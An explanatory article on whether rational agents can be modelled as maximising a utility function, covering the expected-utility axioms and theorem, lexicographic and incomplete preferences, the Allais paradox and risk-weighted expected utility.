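# Can Every Rational Agent Be Modelled as Maximising a Utility Function?

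## How a preference ranking becomes a numerical score

In economics and decision theory, a utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. The agent can be anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Economists use utility functions to describe what consumers buy, and researchers in artificial intelligence use them, or similar functions, to specify what a machine should do. Both practices rest on the general claim that whatever an agent wants can be written as a single number for it to maximise. On this view, even a person's desire for a quiet life and a clear conscience could be scored, though the scoring rule would be complicated.

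A well-known version of this claim comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical feedback. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) started from preferences and set out to determine exactly what a goal must be like for Sutton's proposal to hold.

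### Three things the claim can mean

The claim that every agent maximises a utility function may mean that, given a record of an agent's choices, we can assign numbers to the options so that the agent always chose the highest-scoring one available. It may instead mean that the agent's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, a short list of consistency conditions set out below. Or it may mean that the agent internally estimates a quantity for each option, and these estimates determine what it does.

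An agent's choices can fit a numerical score even if the agent never calculates one. A chess program that rates the positions it could reach, and plays towards the one with the best rating, does calculate and pursue a number. A café customer who always takes tea over coffee and coffee over milk does no arithmetic, yet her choices fit scores of 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for milk. Her orders don't show whether her preferences obey the axioms, because the axioms also cover preferences between gambles, and she has only chosen between drinks.

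These three claims therefore need different evidence. Fitting a utility function to behaviour requires a record of the behaviour and some freedom to choose what the numbers are assigned to. Checking the axioms requires knowing how the agent would choose between options it may never meet. Finding out whether an agent computes a score requires examining its internal workings, since two agents could make all the same choices, one by calculation and the other by habit. The classical theorem concerns the axioms. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) carefully states its conclusion, that any agent satisfying them behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of a utility function. Levine also notes the serious drawback that this picture assumes unlimited computing power. An agent that actually maximised expected utility would have to compare policies across a number of possible futures that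 grows exponentially. This objection weighs most heavily against the claim that agents compute and pursue a number, since an agent with few options could satisfy the axioms without calculating anything.

### Preferences, outcomes and lotteries

A utility function is built from a preference relation, which records, for each pair of options, whether the agent prefers one, is indifferent, or has no preference. A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, A ~ B means that it is indifferent between them, and A ≽ B means that it either prefers A or is indifferent. Indifference is easy to confuse with having no preference. An agent that would be equally satisfied with an apple or a banana is indifferent between them. Bowling and colleagues contrast this with virtues such as justice and mercy, which some philosophers hold to be incomparable. Someone who can't weigh justice against mercy hasn't judged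 them equal, so it would be wrong to record her as indifferent.

For economists of the "revealed preference" school, an entry in this record saying that an agent prefers tea to coffee is correct if the agent is disposed to choose tea over coffee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement about which option is better, which explains the choice and is distinct from it. If preferences are only dispositions to choose, and the agent always has to choose something, the record has no gaps, so nobody needs to argue that a rational agent's record must be complete. But a record of judgements may have gaps even if the agent always picks something.

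The options can be outcomes, lotteries or policies. An outcome is whatever the scores are attached to, such as an apple or the state of the whole world at some moment. It can also be a history, the full sequence of what an agent observed and did. A lottery yields different outcomes with stated probabilities. A policy is a rule for what the agent does after every possible history, for instance "take an umbrella whenever rain is forecast".

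A policy and an environment together determine a lottery over histories. In a particular climate, for example, the umbrella policy gives each possible sequence of forecasts, umbrellas and soakings a definite probability. This is calculated by multiplying, across all steps, the chance that the environment produces each observation and the chance that the policy responds with each action. An agent comparing two policies is therefore comparing two lotteries over histories. In the set-up that Bowling and colleagues use, the goal is a ranking of histories and lotteries over them, defined without reference to the environment. The environment then limits which of these the agent can bring about.

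### Numbering a ranking

With finitely many options, two axioms are enough to guarantee that the options can be given numerical scores that match the agent's ranking. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C.

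We can score each option by counting the options that the agent ranks no higher than it, including the option itself. For the café customer, this gives tea 3, coffee 2 and milk 1. These scores always match the agent's ranking. If the agent prefers X to Y, then by transitivity every option that counts towards Y's score also counts towards X's. X also counts towards its own score but not towards Y's, so X scores higher. If the agent is indifferent between X and Y, the same options count towards both scores, so the scores are equal.

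Conversely, a ranking that matches a set of numbers must be complete and transitive. Any two numbers can be compared, and if one number is at least as great as a second, and the second is at least as great as a third, then the first is at least as great as the third. No numbers can represent the preferences of an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, because the number for apples would have to be greater than itself.

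Scores obtained this way are ordinal, meaning that only their order carries information. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, illustrates this with the same three drinks: if someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, scores of 100, 0 and −8 are just as correct as 3, 2 and 1.

Ordinal scores, which only record the order of outcomes, are not enough for comparing gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one gamble gives an even chance of two outcomes with ordinal scores 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes with scores 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Raising the top score from 5 to 10 leaves the order of the four outcomes unchanged, so the new scores are just as legitimate, but the averages are now 3 and 5 and the second gamble looks better. Comparing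 gambles by their averages therefore requires cardinal scores, in which the relative sizes of the gaps between scores are also meaningful.

### Where the gaps could come from

Averaging is much older than any theory of where the numbers come from. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces it to Blaise Pascal's correspondence with Pierre Fermat about how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game. Pascal valued each player's position at its average payout in money. As a general rule, this can give implausible valuations. Suppose a ticket pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each of the infinitely many possible prizes adds fifty cents to the average, so a follower of Pascal's rule should pay any finite price for the ticket, which almost nobody would do.

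Daniel Bernoulli answered in 1738 that people should average the satisfaction money brings, and he assumed this satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their total wealth. For someone who owns nothing else, the infinite ticket is then worth $2, and an even gamble between $50 and $150 is worth about $87. This explains why a sensible person might prefer a sure $100 to the gamble.

However, Bernoulli used the same utility curve for everyone, and it covered only money. If people differ in what they value, each needs their own utility function, and probably nobody can find precise numbers for one by introspection. By the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" had concluded that no such numbers existed. They argued that choices can show that someone likes tea more than coffee, but not that she likes it twice as much. If they were right, the rule "choose the gamble with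 the highest average score" gave no guidance, because the answer would depend on an arbitrary choice of numbering.

In 1926 Frank Ramsey showed how to derive a numerical score from choices under uncertainty, which carry more information than choices between sure things. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, contains a simpler version of the idea, which became the standard one.

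### The four axioms and the theorem

Their result is a representation theorem, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising a number. The axioms govern preferences over lotteries and use one operation, mixing. If L and N are lotteries, pL + (1−p)N is the lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, gives an example with three outcomes. L has probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, N has probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and p is 0.6, so the mixture has probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

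The axioms apply to all lotteries L, M and N, and a sure outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1.

- *Completeness*: the agent prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them. L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- *Transitivity*: rankings carry over along a chain. If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- *Continuity*: if the agent ranks M between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. If L ≽ M ≽ N, there is a p from 0 to 1 such that pL + (1−p)N ~ M.
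- *Independence*: mixing the same third option into two lotteries does not change which is preferred. For every p strictly between 0 and 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N.

Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that an agent would not risk even a tiny chance of them for a small gain. Many people would say death is such an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people will cross a street to pick up a dropped $10 bill, and so accept a very small chance of death for a modest gain.

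Bowling and colleagues argue for the independence axiom by imagining two coins with the same bias. Both yield chocolate on tails, but on heads one yields an apple and the other a banana. An agent that prefers apples to bananas should prefer to flip the apple coin, whatever the bias, because its choice of coin only affects what it gets on heads. The argument is attractive, but independence is also the axiom that people most famously violate.

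The theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't care how many stages a gamble has, so it values a lottery over lottery tickets the same as a single draw with the same overall odds. Some presentations, including Schwarz's, list this as a fifth axiom called "reduction of compound lotteries". Others, such as Li's, build it in by defining a lottery only by the probabilities of its final outcomes.

Now the theorem. Take a finite set of outcomes and a preference relation over all the lotteries on them. The relation satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that, for all lotteries L and M,

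L ≽ M if and only if Σ L(x)·u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)·u(x).

Here L(x) is the probability that L gives to outcome x, and the sums run over all outcomes. Each sum is an expected utility, which is the average score of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The function u is nearly unique, since any other function whose expected utilities give the same ranking has the form a·u + b, where a is a positive number and b is any number. Li has written proofs of both existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every inference.

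### Building the score

The proof also provides a method for measuring an agent's utility function. Suppose that an agent prefers an apple (A) to a banana (B) and a banana to chocolate (C). The ranking fixes the order of the scores. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so we can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. We then need to find the banana's score, u(B), which lies between 0 and 1.

We can find the banana's utility by offering the agent a choice between a banana for certain and a lottery that gives an apple with probability p and chocolate otherwise. The agent takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and the banana when p is close to 0, so by continuity there is some p at which it is indifferent. If this happens at 70 per cent apple and 30 per cent chocolate, the lottery has expected utility 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The banana is exactly as good, so u(B) = 0.7.

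The banana's utility of 0.7 came from one comparison, but it also has consequences for others. A fair coin flip between apple and chocolate has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent should choose the banana over the coin flip. An agent that prefers apples to chocolate would violate the axioms if it took the coin flip, because it would be ranking a 50 per cent chance of an apple above a banana while ranking the banana level with a 70 per cent chance.

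The method can also score outcomes beyond the original three. Suppose the agent likes mangoes even more than apples, and is indifferent between a sure apple and an even gamble between mango and chocolate. Half the mango's score must then equal the apple's score of 1, so a mango scores 2. Suppose it also likes turnips even less than chocolate, and is indifferent between sure chocolate and an even gamble between apple and turnip. Half the apple's score plus half the turnip's must then equal chocolate's score of 0, so a turnip scores −1.

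Scores that come from two-prize gambles also rank more complicated lotteries correctly. Take a lottery that yields an apple with probability 0.2, a banana with probability 0.5 and chocolate with probability 0.3. The agent is indifferent between a banana and the 70/30 lottery over apple and chocolate, so by independence it is also indifferent to replacing the banana with that lottery. This leaves only apple and chocolate as prizes, and the overall chance of an apple is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55, which is also the expected utility of the original lottery.

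The same substitution works for any lottery over any finite set of outcomes. The agent is indifferent between that lottery and one that gives the best outcome with some probability and the worst otherwise. That probability is the original lottery's expected utility on a scale from 0 to 1. We must still show that the agent always prefers a larger chance of the best outcome. A 55 per cent chance of an apple and a 50 per cent chance, with chocolate otherwise, can be arranged to give the same prize except in an event of probability 0.05, where the first gives an apple and the second gives chocolate. By independence, only that event matters to the preference, so an agent who prefers apples to chocolate prefers the 55 per cent chance. Because the agent is indifferent between each original lottery and its two-prize equivalent, transitivity implies that it ranks the original lotteries by expected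 utility.

### What the numbers mean

The choice of 1 and 0 for apple and chocolate was arbitrary. If we multiply every score by 10 and add 5, the apple gets 15, the banana 12 and the chocolate 5, but nothing about the agent changes. The 70/30 lottery now has expected utility 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12, still equal to the banana's, and the coin flip has 10, which is still less.

| | Apple | Banana | Chocolate | 70/30 lottery | Coin flip |
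|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Rescaled | 15 | 12 | 5 | 12 | 10 |

So it means nothing to say that the agent values a banana at 12, or that an apple is worth three times as much as chocolate, since the apple claim is true on one scale and false on the other. Differences on their own are also meaningless, because the step from banana to apple is 0.3 on one scale and 3 on the other. The ratio of differences stays the same. On both scales, the step from banana to apple is three sevenths of the step from chocolate to banana.

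Temperature in everyday units behaves the same way. Twenty degrees Celsius is twice ten, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, which are not in a ratio of two to one. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps remain equal when converted to Fahrenheit.

So scores of this kind can't be compared between agents. Two people may have the same preferences over both sure things and lotteries, and therefore the same utility function, even though one is delighted by the best outcome and the other finds it the least bad one available. The 0.7 also doesn't straightforwardly measure how much the agent likes bananas. The construction gives the same number to an agent that likes bananas almost as much as apples and to one that likes them only moderately but dislikes taking chances, because both will want a high chance of an apple before giving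 up a banana.

### Probabilities from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have stated probabilities, but most choices don't. In an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, a cook has to decide whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette without knowing whether the egg is rotten. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage treated each act as an assignment of outcomes to possible states of the world. Breaking the egg into the omelette gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and no omelette if it is rotten. He then recovered the agent's beliefs, as well as its scores, from its preferences among acts. If an agent would rather stake a prize on rain than stake the same prize on snow, it considers rain more probable. One of Savage's axioms guarantees that the size of the prize doesn't affect this preference. Such bets only put events in order of probability. To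 get numbers, Savage needed to compare them with events of known and arbitrarily small probability, such as long runs of coin tosses. Suppose an agent considers the coin fair, prefers betting on rain to betting on two heads in a row, and prefers betting on a single head to betting on rain. It then gives rain a probability between 1/4 and 1/2, and longer runs narrow the interval. Once the events have probabilities, acts become lotteries and the earlier construction supplies the scores. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the full result is that an agent that satisfies Savage's six axioms ranks acts by expected utility, relative to exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique up to scale and zero point.

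The preference relation has to cover every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts that nobody could perform, such as one that brings about a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

### Which comes first

The fruit example seems circular, because the method finds the banana's score by assuming that the agent values lotteries at their expected utility, which is also what the theorem concludes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* answers this worry by describing the method as the usual principle run backwards, inferring scores from choices. Measuring any hidden quantity requires some assumption of this sort. The method can fail if, for example, an agent ranks bananas between apples and chocolate but prefers a sure banana to every lottery between apples and chocolate. No probability p then makes the agent indifferent, so the banana gets no score. The axioms are exactly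 the conditions that rule out this and similar failures.

Buchak distinguishes two views of where the utility function comes from. On one, which she calls constructivism after a term of the philosopher James Dreier's, preferences define the function. On the other, the function exists independently and preferences only help an observer discover it. The choice between these views affects what "maximise expected utility" could mean as advice. It could mean that you should maximise the expectation of the utility function you already have, or that you should have preferences such that there is some utility function whose expectation you maximise. Only the second is equivalent to obeying the axioms. The first makes sense for an agent that already has a utility function, perhaps in the form of desires with definite strengths, and could fail to act on it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the function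 an observer constructs from such an agent's preferences will match the strengths of its desires.

Dreier (1996), in *Rational Preference*, hoped that decision theory could serve as an account of practical rationality, and asked what "utility" would have to mean if it did. He answered that the score is built from the agent's preferences, so "maximise expected utility" adds no advice to "obey the axioms". An agent whose preferences break the axioms has no utility function of this kind, and so no expected utility to maximise, while one whose preferences obey them already ranks every lottery by expected utility. For example, the banana scores 0.7 only because the fruit-eater regards it as equal to a 70 per cent chance of an apple. From that preference, the axioms lead to choosing the banana over the coin flip without any comparison of their scores, 0.7 and 0.5.

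## Preferences that expected utility cannot represent

If an agent's preferences break one of the four axioms, a numerical representation may still exist, and its form depends on which axiom fails. No numerical score can represent cyclic preferences, which violate transitivity, and few people defend them. But many thoughtful people reject continuity, completeness or independence, and each of these axioms has a standard counterexample.

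### Safety before money

Suppose a traveller compares trips by safety, and considers price only when two trips are equally safe. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties.

A numerical score can represent some preferences that give one criterion strict priority over another. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, imagine a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats, and a customer who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. If we number the rows from the front and the columns from the left, the score 50 × row − column + 1 matches her preferences exactly. The best seat in row 10 scores 500 and the worst seat in row 11 scores 501. The score works because a row has only 50 seats, so moving sideways can add at most 49 points, while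 moving straight back one row adds 50.

This trick fails once the first consideration can vary continuously, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954. Let a trip's safety be any real number from 0 to 1, and let each trip come in a cheap and an expensive version. Suppose some score represented the traveller's preferences. At every safety level she prefers the cheap version, so it scores higher than the expensive one, and the two scores mark the ends of an interval on the number line. She also prefers an expensive trip to any cheap trip that is less safe, so the interval for a higher safety level lies entirely above the interval for a lower one, and no two intervals overlap.

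Every interval, however short, contains a rational number, meaning a fraction of two whole numbers. Since the intervals don't overlap, we can pick a different fraction for each safety level. We can write all the fractions in a single endless list, but Georg Cantor proved that no such list can include every real number between 0 and 1. There are therefore too few fractions to give each safety level its own, so the score can't exist.

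The traveller's preferences are still complete and transitive. Those two axioms guarantee a score when there are finitely many options, but not in general. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, complained that finance textbooks got this wrong, and named one by Fama and Miller. Preferences that allow some trade-offs can also lack a score. In an example from Banerjee (2018), in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*, a car buyer first rates each car on its mix of safety and mileage, so that more of one can make up for less of the other, and then breaks ties by mileage. Debreu's argument can still apply, because the buyer may need a separate interval for each of a continuum of ratings.

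If the options can be written in a list, even an endless one, a score exists. Dean proves this in the lecture notes *Utility Maximization 2* by working down the list. The first option gets any number. Each later option gets the same number as an earlier option it ties with or, if there is no tie, a number above those of the earlier options it beats and below those of the earlier options that beat it. Such a number always exists because there is another number between any two different numbers. Debreu's argument might therefore seem to be a curiosity about the real numbers, since nobody measures safety to infinitely many decimal places.

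The problem returns when we add gambles, even with only three outcomes: the traveller is injured, she arrives safely with nothing, or she arrives safely with $100. We can score these outcomes 0, 1 and 2. But continuity requires some probability p at which she is indifferent between arriving safely with nothing and a gamble in which she arrives safely with $100 with probability p and is injured otherwise. She refuses the gamble whenever p is less than 1, because it exposes her to injury, and accepts it when p is exactly 1, because she gets $100 without risk. No value of p makes her indifferent, so her preferences violate continuity.

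Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, turn this pattern into an axiom they call Safety First. Under this axiom, some outcome is so bad that any gamble with a positive chance of it, however small, is worse than every gamble with no chance of it. Debreu's argument also applies here, because the probability of arriving safely can be any real number between 0 and 1, and at each probability the traveller prefers the gamble that comes with $100 to the one that comes with nothing. So no real-valued score represents her preferences over all the lotteries on these three outcomes. For lotteries whose probabilities are rational numbers, Dean's method produces a score, but we still can't obtain it by averaging scores for the three outcomes.

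### Ordered lists and infinite numbers

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed how to represent an agent who satisfies every axiom except continuity. With finitely many outcomes, each outcome gets an ordered list of numbers instead of a single number. The agent averages the lists entry by entry, using the probabilities as weights, and compares the results in dictionary order, by the first entry, then by the second if the first entries tie, and so on.

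Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how long the lists must be, but Shakerinava and colleagues show that two entries are enough for an agent that has one "infinitely bad" outcome and is otherwise continuous. The unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0), and each safe outcome gets 0 followed by an ordinary utility. Suppose the traveller's ordinary utility is the number of dollars she ends up with. A trip that is 99.9 per cent safe and pays $100 on safe arrival averages (−0.001, 99.9). One that is 99.8 per cent safe and pays $1 million averages (−0.002, 998,000). She takes the $100 trip because −0.001 is greater than −0.002, and the second entries would matter only if the first were equal.

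Another option is to keep one number per outcome but allow infinite ones. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (Herzberg, 2009) uses the hyperreals, which extend the real numbers to include numbers larger than every whole number. If *I* is one of these infinite numbers, an outcome with absolute priority over all ordinary ones can have utility *I*, and an outcome with priority over that one can have utility *I*². Even a one-in-a-million chance of *I* is worth more than any ordinary prize. Herzberg's main historical example is Pascal's wager, in which any positive chance of salvation outweighs everything a person could gain by living as an atheist.

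So a defender of expected utility can accept the traveller's preferences as rational and still say that she maximises an average, though the average is no longer a real number. This defence may not be available for preferences that also break independence, since Varma points out that some complete and transitive rankings cannot be represented even by lists with infinitely many entries.

Another defence is to doubt that anyone has these preferences. Two real trips almost never carry exactly the same risk, so price would almost never affect the traveller's choice. She would also give up her life savings to reduce her risk of injury by one in a trillion. People who say that safety comes first usually mean that it matters a great deal, which an ordinary utility function can express with a large penalty for injury. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that strict priorities suit only goals that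 can't be traded off, which may not be common in practice, and that a single number may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

A single number may be enough to represent the traveller's choices from a limited menu. Suppose that the trips on offer differ in price by at most $1,000, and that the smallest difference in their risk of injury is one in 10,000. If we score each trip by deducting its price and $11 million times the probability of injury, the smallest difference in safety is worth $1,100, which is more than any difference in price. This score is an ordinary expected utility, and it ranks every trip on the menu exactly as the traveller does. It would fail only if she were offered a new option, such as a trip that was safer by one in a million and cost $1,000 more. We therefore can't distinguish an absolute priority from a sufficiently large penalty by looking at past choices,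 though the two have different implications for new options.

### Careers that resist comparison

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it "very dubious" whether treating the completeness axiom as valid was an appropriate idealisation. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang developed the best-known argument against the axiom, which concerns small improvements.

Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist might think carefully and prefer neither. If the law firm then offers her another $500 a year, she will prefer the law job with the raise to the law job without it, but she might still not prefer law to music. In that case, she wasn't indifferent between the original careers, because whatever is better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. She neither preferred one career nor was indifferent between them, which violates completeness.

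Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give a weightier example in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. A person must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The paper also cites empirical studies, by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti, which found that people's preferences are incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a utility function can at best approximate what a person prefers.

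Osborne and Rubinstein mention a parent who ranks one option at least as high as another only if all of her children do. Her ranking is transitive, but it leaves two options unranked whenever her children disagree about which is better. One person can rank options in the same way, using several considerations in place of several children. Suppose the would-be lawyer cares about security and fulfilment, with the utilities below, and ranks one option at least as high as another only if it does at least as well on both.

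| | Security | Fulfilment | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Law with the raise | 3.1 | 1 | 2.05 |
| Clarinet | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Coin flip between law and clarinet | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Teaching | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

She prefers law with the raise to law without it, because it offers more security and no less fulfilment. Neither version of the law career is better than the clarinet on both counts, and the clarinet isn't better than either of them on both counts, so she has no preference between the clarinet and either version, as in the story. The table also implies that she prefers teaching to a coin flip between law and the clarinet, even though she has no preference between teaching and either career. An agent with complete preferences that obeyed the other axioms could prefer teaching to the coin flip only if it also preferred teaching to at least one of the two careers.

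Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that if an agent satisfies the standard axioms other than completeness, a set of utility functions can represent its preferences. The proof requires a technical condition on the set of prizes, which any finite set meets. The agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first lottery at least as high an expected utility. If all the functions rank lotteries the same way, as when there is only one, the preferences are complete and the result reduces to the original theorem.

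Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that uses a single utility function but allows for an agent who cannot compare some lotteries. If the agent prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has a higher expected utility, and if the agent is indifferent, the expected utilities are equal. But a higher expected utility no longer implies a preference.

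The averages in the table's last column are utilities of Aumann's kind. Whenever the career-chooser prefers one option to another, the preferred option has the higher average. But law with the raise also has a higher average than the clarinet, 2.05 against 2, although she doesn't prefer it. Equal weights are an arbitrary choice. If we give security nine times the weight of fulfilment, law scores 2.8 and the clarinet 1.2, and reversing the weights reverses the scores. Both weightings fit every preference she has, but they give opposite rankings of law and the clarinet, the two options she can't rank. An agent that maximised either score would never choose an option when it preferred another, but it would always rank law against the clarinet, even though she doesn't.

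### Is indecision a kind of indifference?

The simplest defence of completeness is to treat her indecision as indifference, but this violates another axiom, transitivity. She would be indifferent between law and the clarinet, and between the clarinet and law with the raise, yet she would prefer law with the raise to law without it.

A more careful version of this defence is that she has a utility function but can only detect sizeable differences in it. Osborne and Rubinstein discuss an agent that prefers one option to another if its value is more than 1 higher, and is otherwise indifferent. If law is worth 0, the clarinet 0.8 and law with the raise 1.6, she notices the raise but not the difference between the clarinet and either law job. This reproduces the puzzle with one number per option. However, it also implies that two noticeable raises would always make her prefer law. The clarinet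 can be worth at most 1 more than the original law job, and the two raises add more than 2, so the twice-improved law job beats the clarinet by more than 1. A second $500 seems unlikely to settle the choice for a real person torn between law and music. The defender could reply that differences between careers are harder to detect than differences between salaries, but the threshold would then have to depend on which options she was comparing.

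Another objection to the small-improvement argument is that she has a preference but doesn't know what it is. Someone who can't tell which of two suitcases is heavier will still be unsure after adding a coin to one, even though one is heavier. Perhaps one career would suit her better by her own standards, and $500 isn't enough to overcome her uncertainty about which. This explains her hesitation just as well as incompleteness does. The objection is more convincing if preferences are dispositions to choose, since she will eventually sign one of the contracts, than if they are judgements, since she hasn't made a judgement that she could be ignorant of. A separate argument about completeness concerns whether an agent that simply picks when it has no preference can be exploited.

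Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a practical reason not to fill in gaps in a person's preferences. An AI system that models people with several utilities, or with a range of utilities for each option, can recognise when a choice is hard for them. A system with a single utility function always ranks the options, even when the person it is modelling does not.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published the most famous counterexample to independence. In the usual version, a person makes two choices, and a draw from 100 numbered tickets determines the prize in each.

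| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| C | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

The first choice is between A, $1 million for certain, and B, which has an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between C, an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, and D, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people choose A and D. They would rather not risk a guaranteed $1 million, but when they will probably get nothing either way, they accept a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize.

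No utility function agrees with them. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If the agent maximises expected utility and prefers A to B, then

u(1) > 0.89·u(1) + 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0),

and subtracting 0.89·u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0).

If it prefers D to C, then

0.10·u(5) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(1) + 0.89·u(0),

and subtracting 0.89·u(0) from both sides leaves

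0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1).

The two results contradict each other whatever the utilities are. Neither extreme caution nor assuming that money quickly loses its value as a person gets richer removes the contradiction, because both only change the three utilities.

The table shows why this violates independence. A and B give the same prize on tickets 1 to 89, and so do C and D. If we cover up that column, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Independence requires that the covered column make no difference to the choice, but it does for people who choose A and D.

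According to the review of *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one can respond in three ways: by rejecting expected utility theory, by calling the choices irrational, or by redescribing the outcomes so that the choices fit the theory, for instance by counting disappointment as part of what the person receives.

Savage took the second of these views, and he had made the mistake himself. He at first chose as most people do in a version of Allais's problem. He then laid the gambles out by ticket number, saw that his choice couldn't change the outcome in the column they shared, and concluded that his preference for D over C had been an error. The reasoning is hard to fault if we consider the tickets one at a time. If the draw is from 1 to 89, his choice makes no difference, and if it is from 90 to 100, he faces the same decision in both problems.

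The philosopher Lara Buchak, whose book *Risk and Rationality* the review discussed, thinks the choices are reasonable as they stand. Going through the tickets one at a time leaves out a feature of the gamble as a whole. Option A guarantees $1 million only because of what is on tickets 1 to 89. Someone who cares about guarantees can't ignore those tickets, even though they are the same for A and B.

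### A number that is not an expected utility

Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, gives each gamble a number that depends on the agent's attitude to risk as well as its utilities. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that an outcome's weight depends on both its own probability and the probability of doing strictly better.

The calculation starts with the utility of the gamble's worst outcome, since the agent is sure to get at least that. It then goes through the better outcomes in order, adding each one's gain in utility over the outcome below, multiplied by r(p). Here p is the probability of getting at least that much, and the function r represents the agent's attitude to risk. With r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expected utility. With r(p) = p², uncertain improvements get less weight than their probability, so the agent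 is cautious. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) points out that with r(p) = √p they get more weight, for example 10 per cent for a 1 per cent chance, so the agent seeks risk.

The cautious agent has r(p) = p². If its utilities for nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 1.5, option A is worth 1. Option B gives a 99 per cent chance of at least $1 million, which contributes 0.99² × 1 = 0.9801, and a 10 per cent chance of a further 0.5 units of utility, which contributes 0.10² × 0.5 = 0.005, for a total of 0.9851. Option C is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, and option D is worth 0.10² × 1.5 = 0.015. The agent therefore prefers A to B and D to C, which is the common pattern.

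| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.04 | 0.9851 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.015 |

Switching from A to B, or from C to D, reduces the chance of winning at least $1 million by one percentage point and adds a 10 per cent chance of the further half unit of utility. Under expected utility, the loss is 0.01 and the gain is 0.05 in both cases, so both switches are improvements. Under the risk-weighted rule, the gain is 0.005 in both cases, but the loss is more than nine times as large when a certain win becomes a 99 per cent chance (0.0199) as when an 11 per cent chance becomes a 10 per cent chance (0.0021).

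The rule also separates how much an agent likes an outcome from how much it dislikes gambling, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's method combines in a single number. If the fruit-eater's attitude to risk is r(p) = p², its indifference between a banana and a 70 per cent chance of an apple means that the banana has a utility of 0.49 instead of 0.7. We can't tell from this comparison alone which number is right, so separating the two attitudes requires evidence from more gambles.

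Philosophers disagree about whether the rule vindicates the Allais choices. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg argue that winning $1 million is more like another gamble, over how the rest of one's life will go, than a final outcome, so the "guaranteed" option guarantees much less than it appears to in the table. They doubt that the rule still favours A and D once the gambles are described this way. In *Replies to Commentators* (2017), Buchak defends her treatment of the Allais preferences against them and James Joyce.

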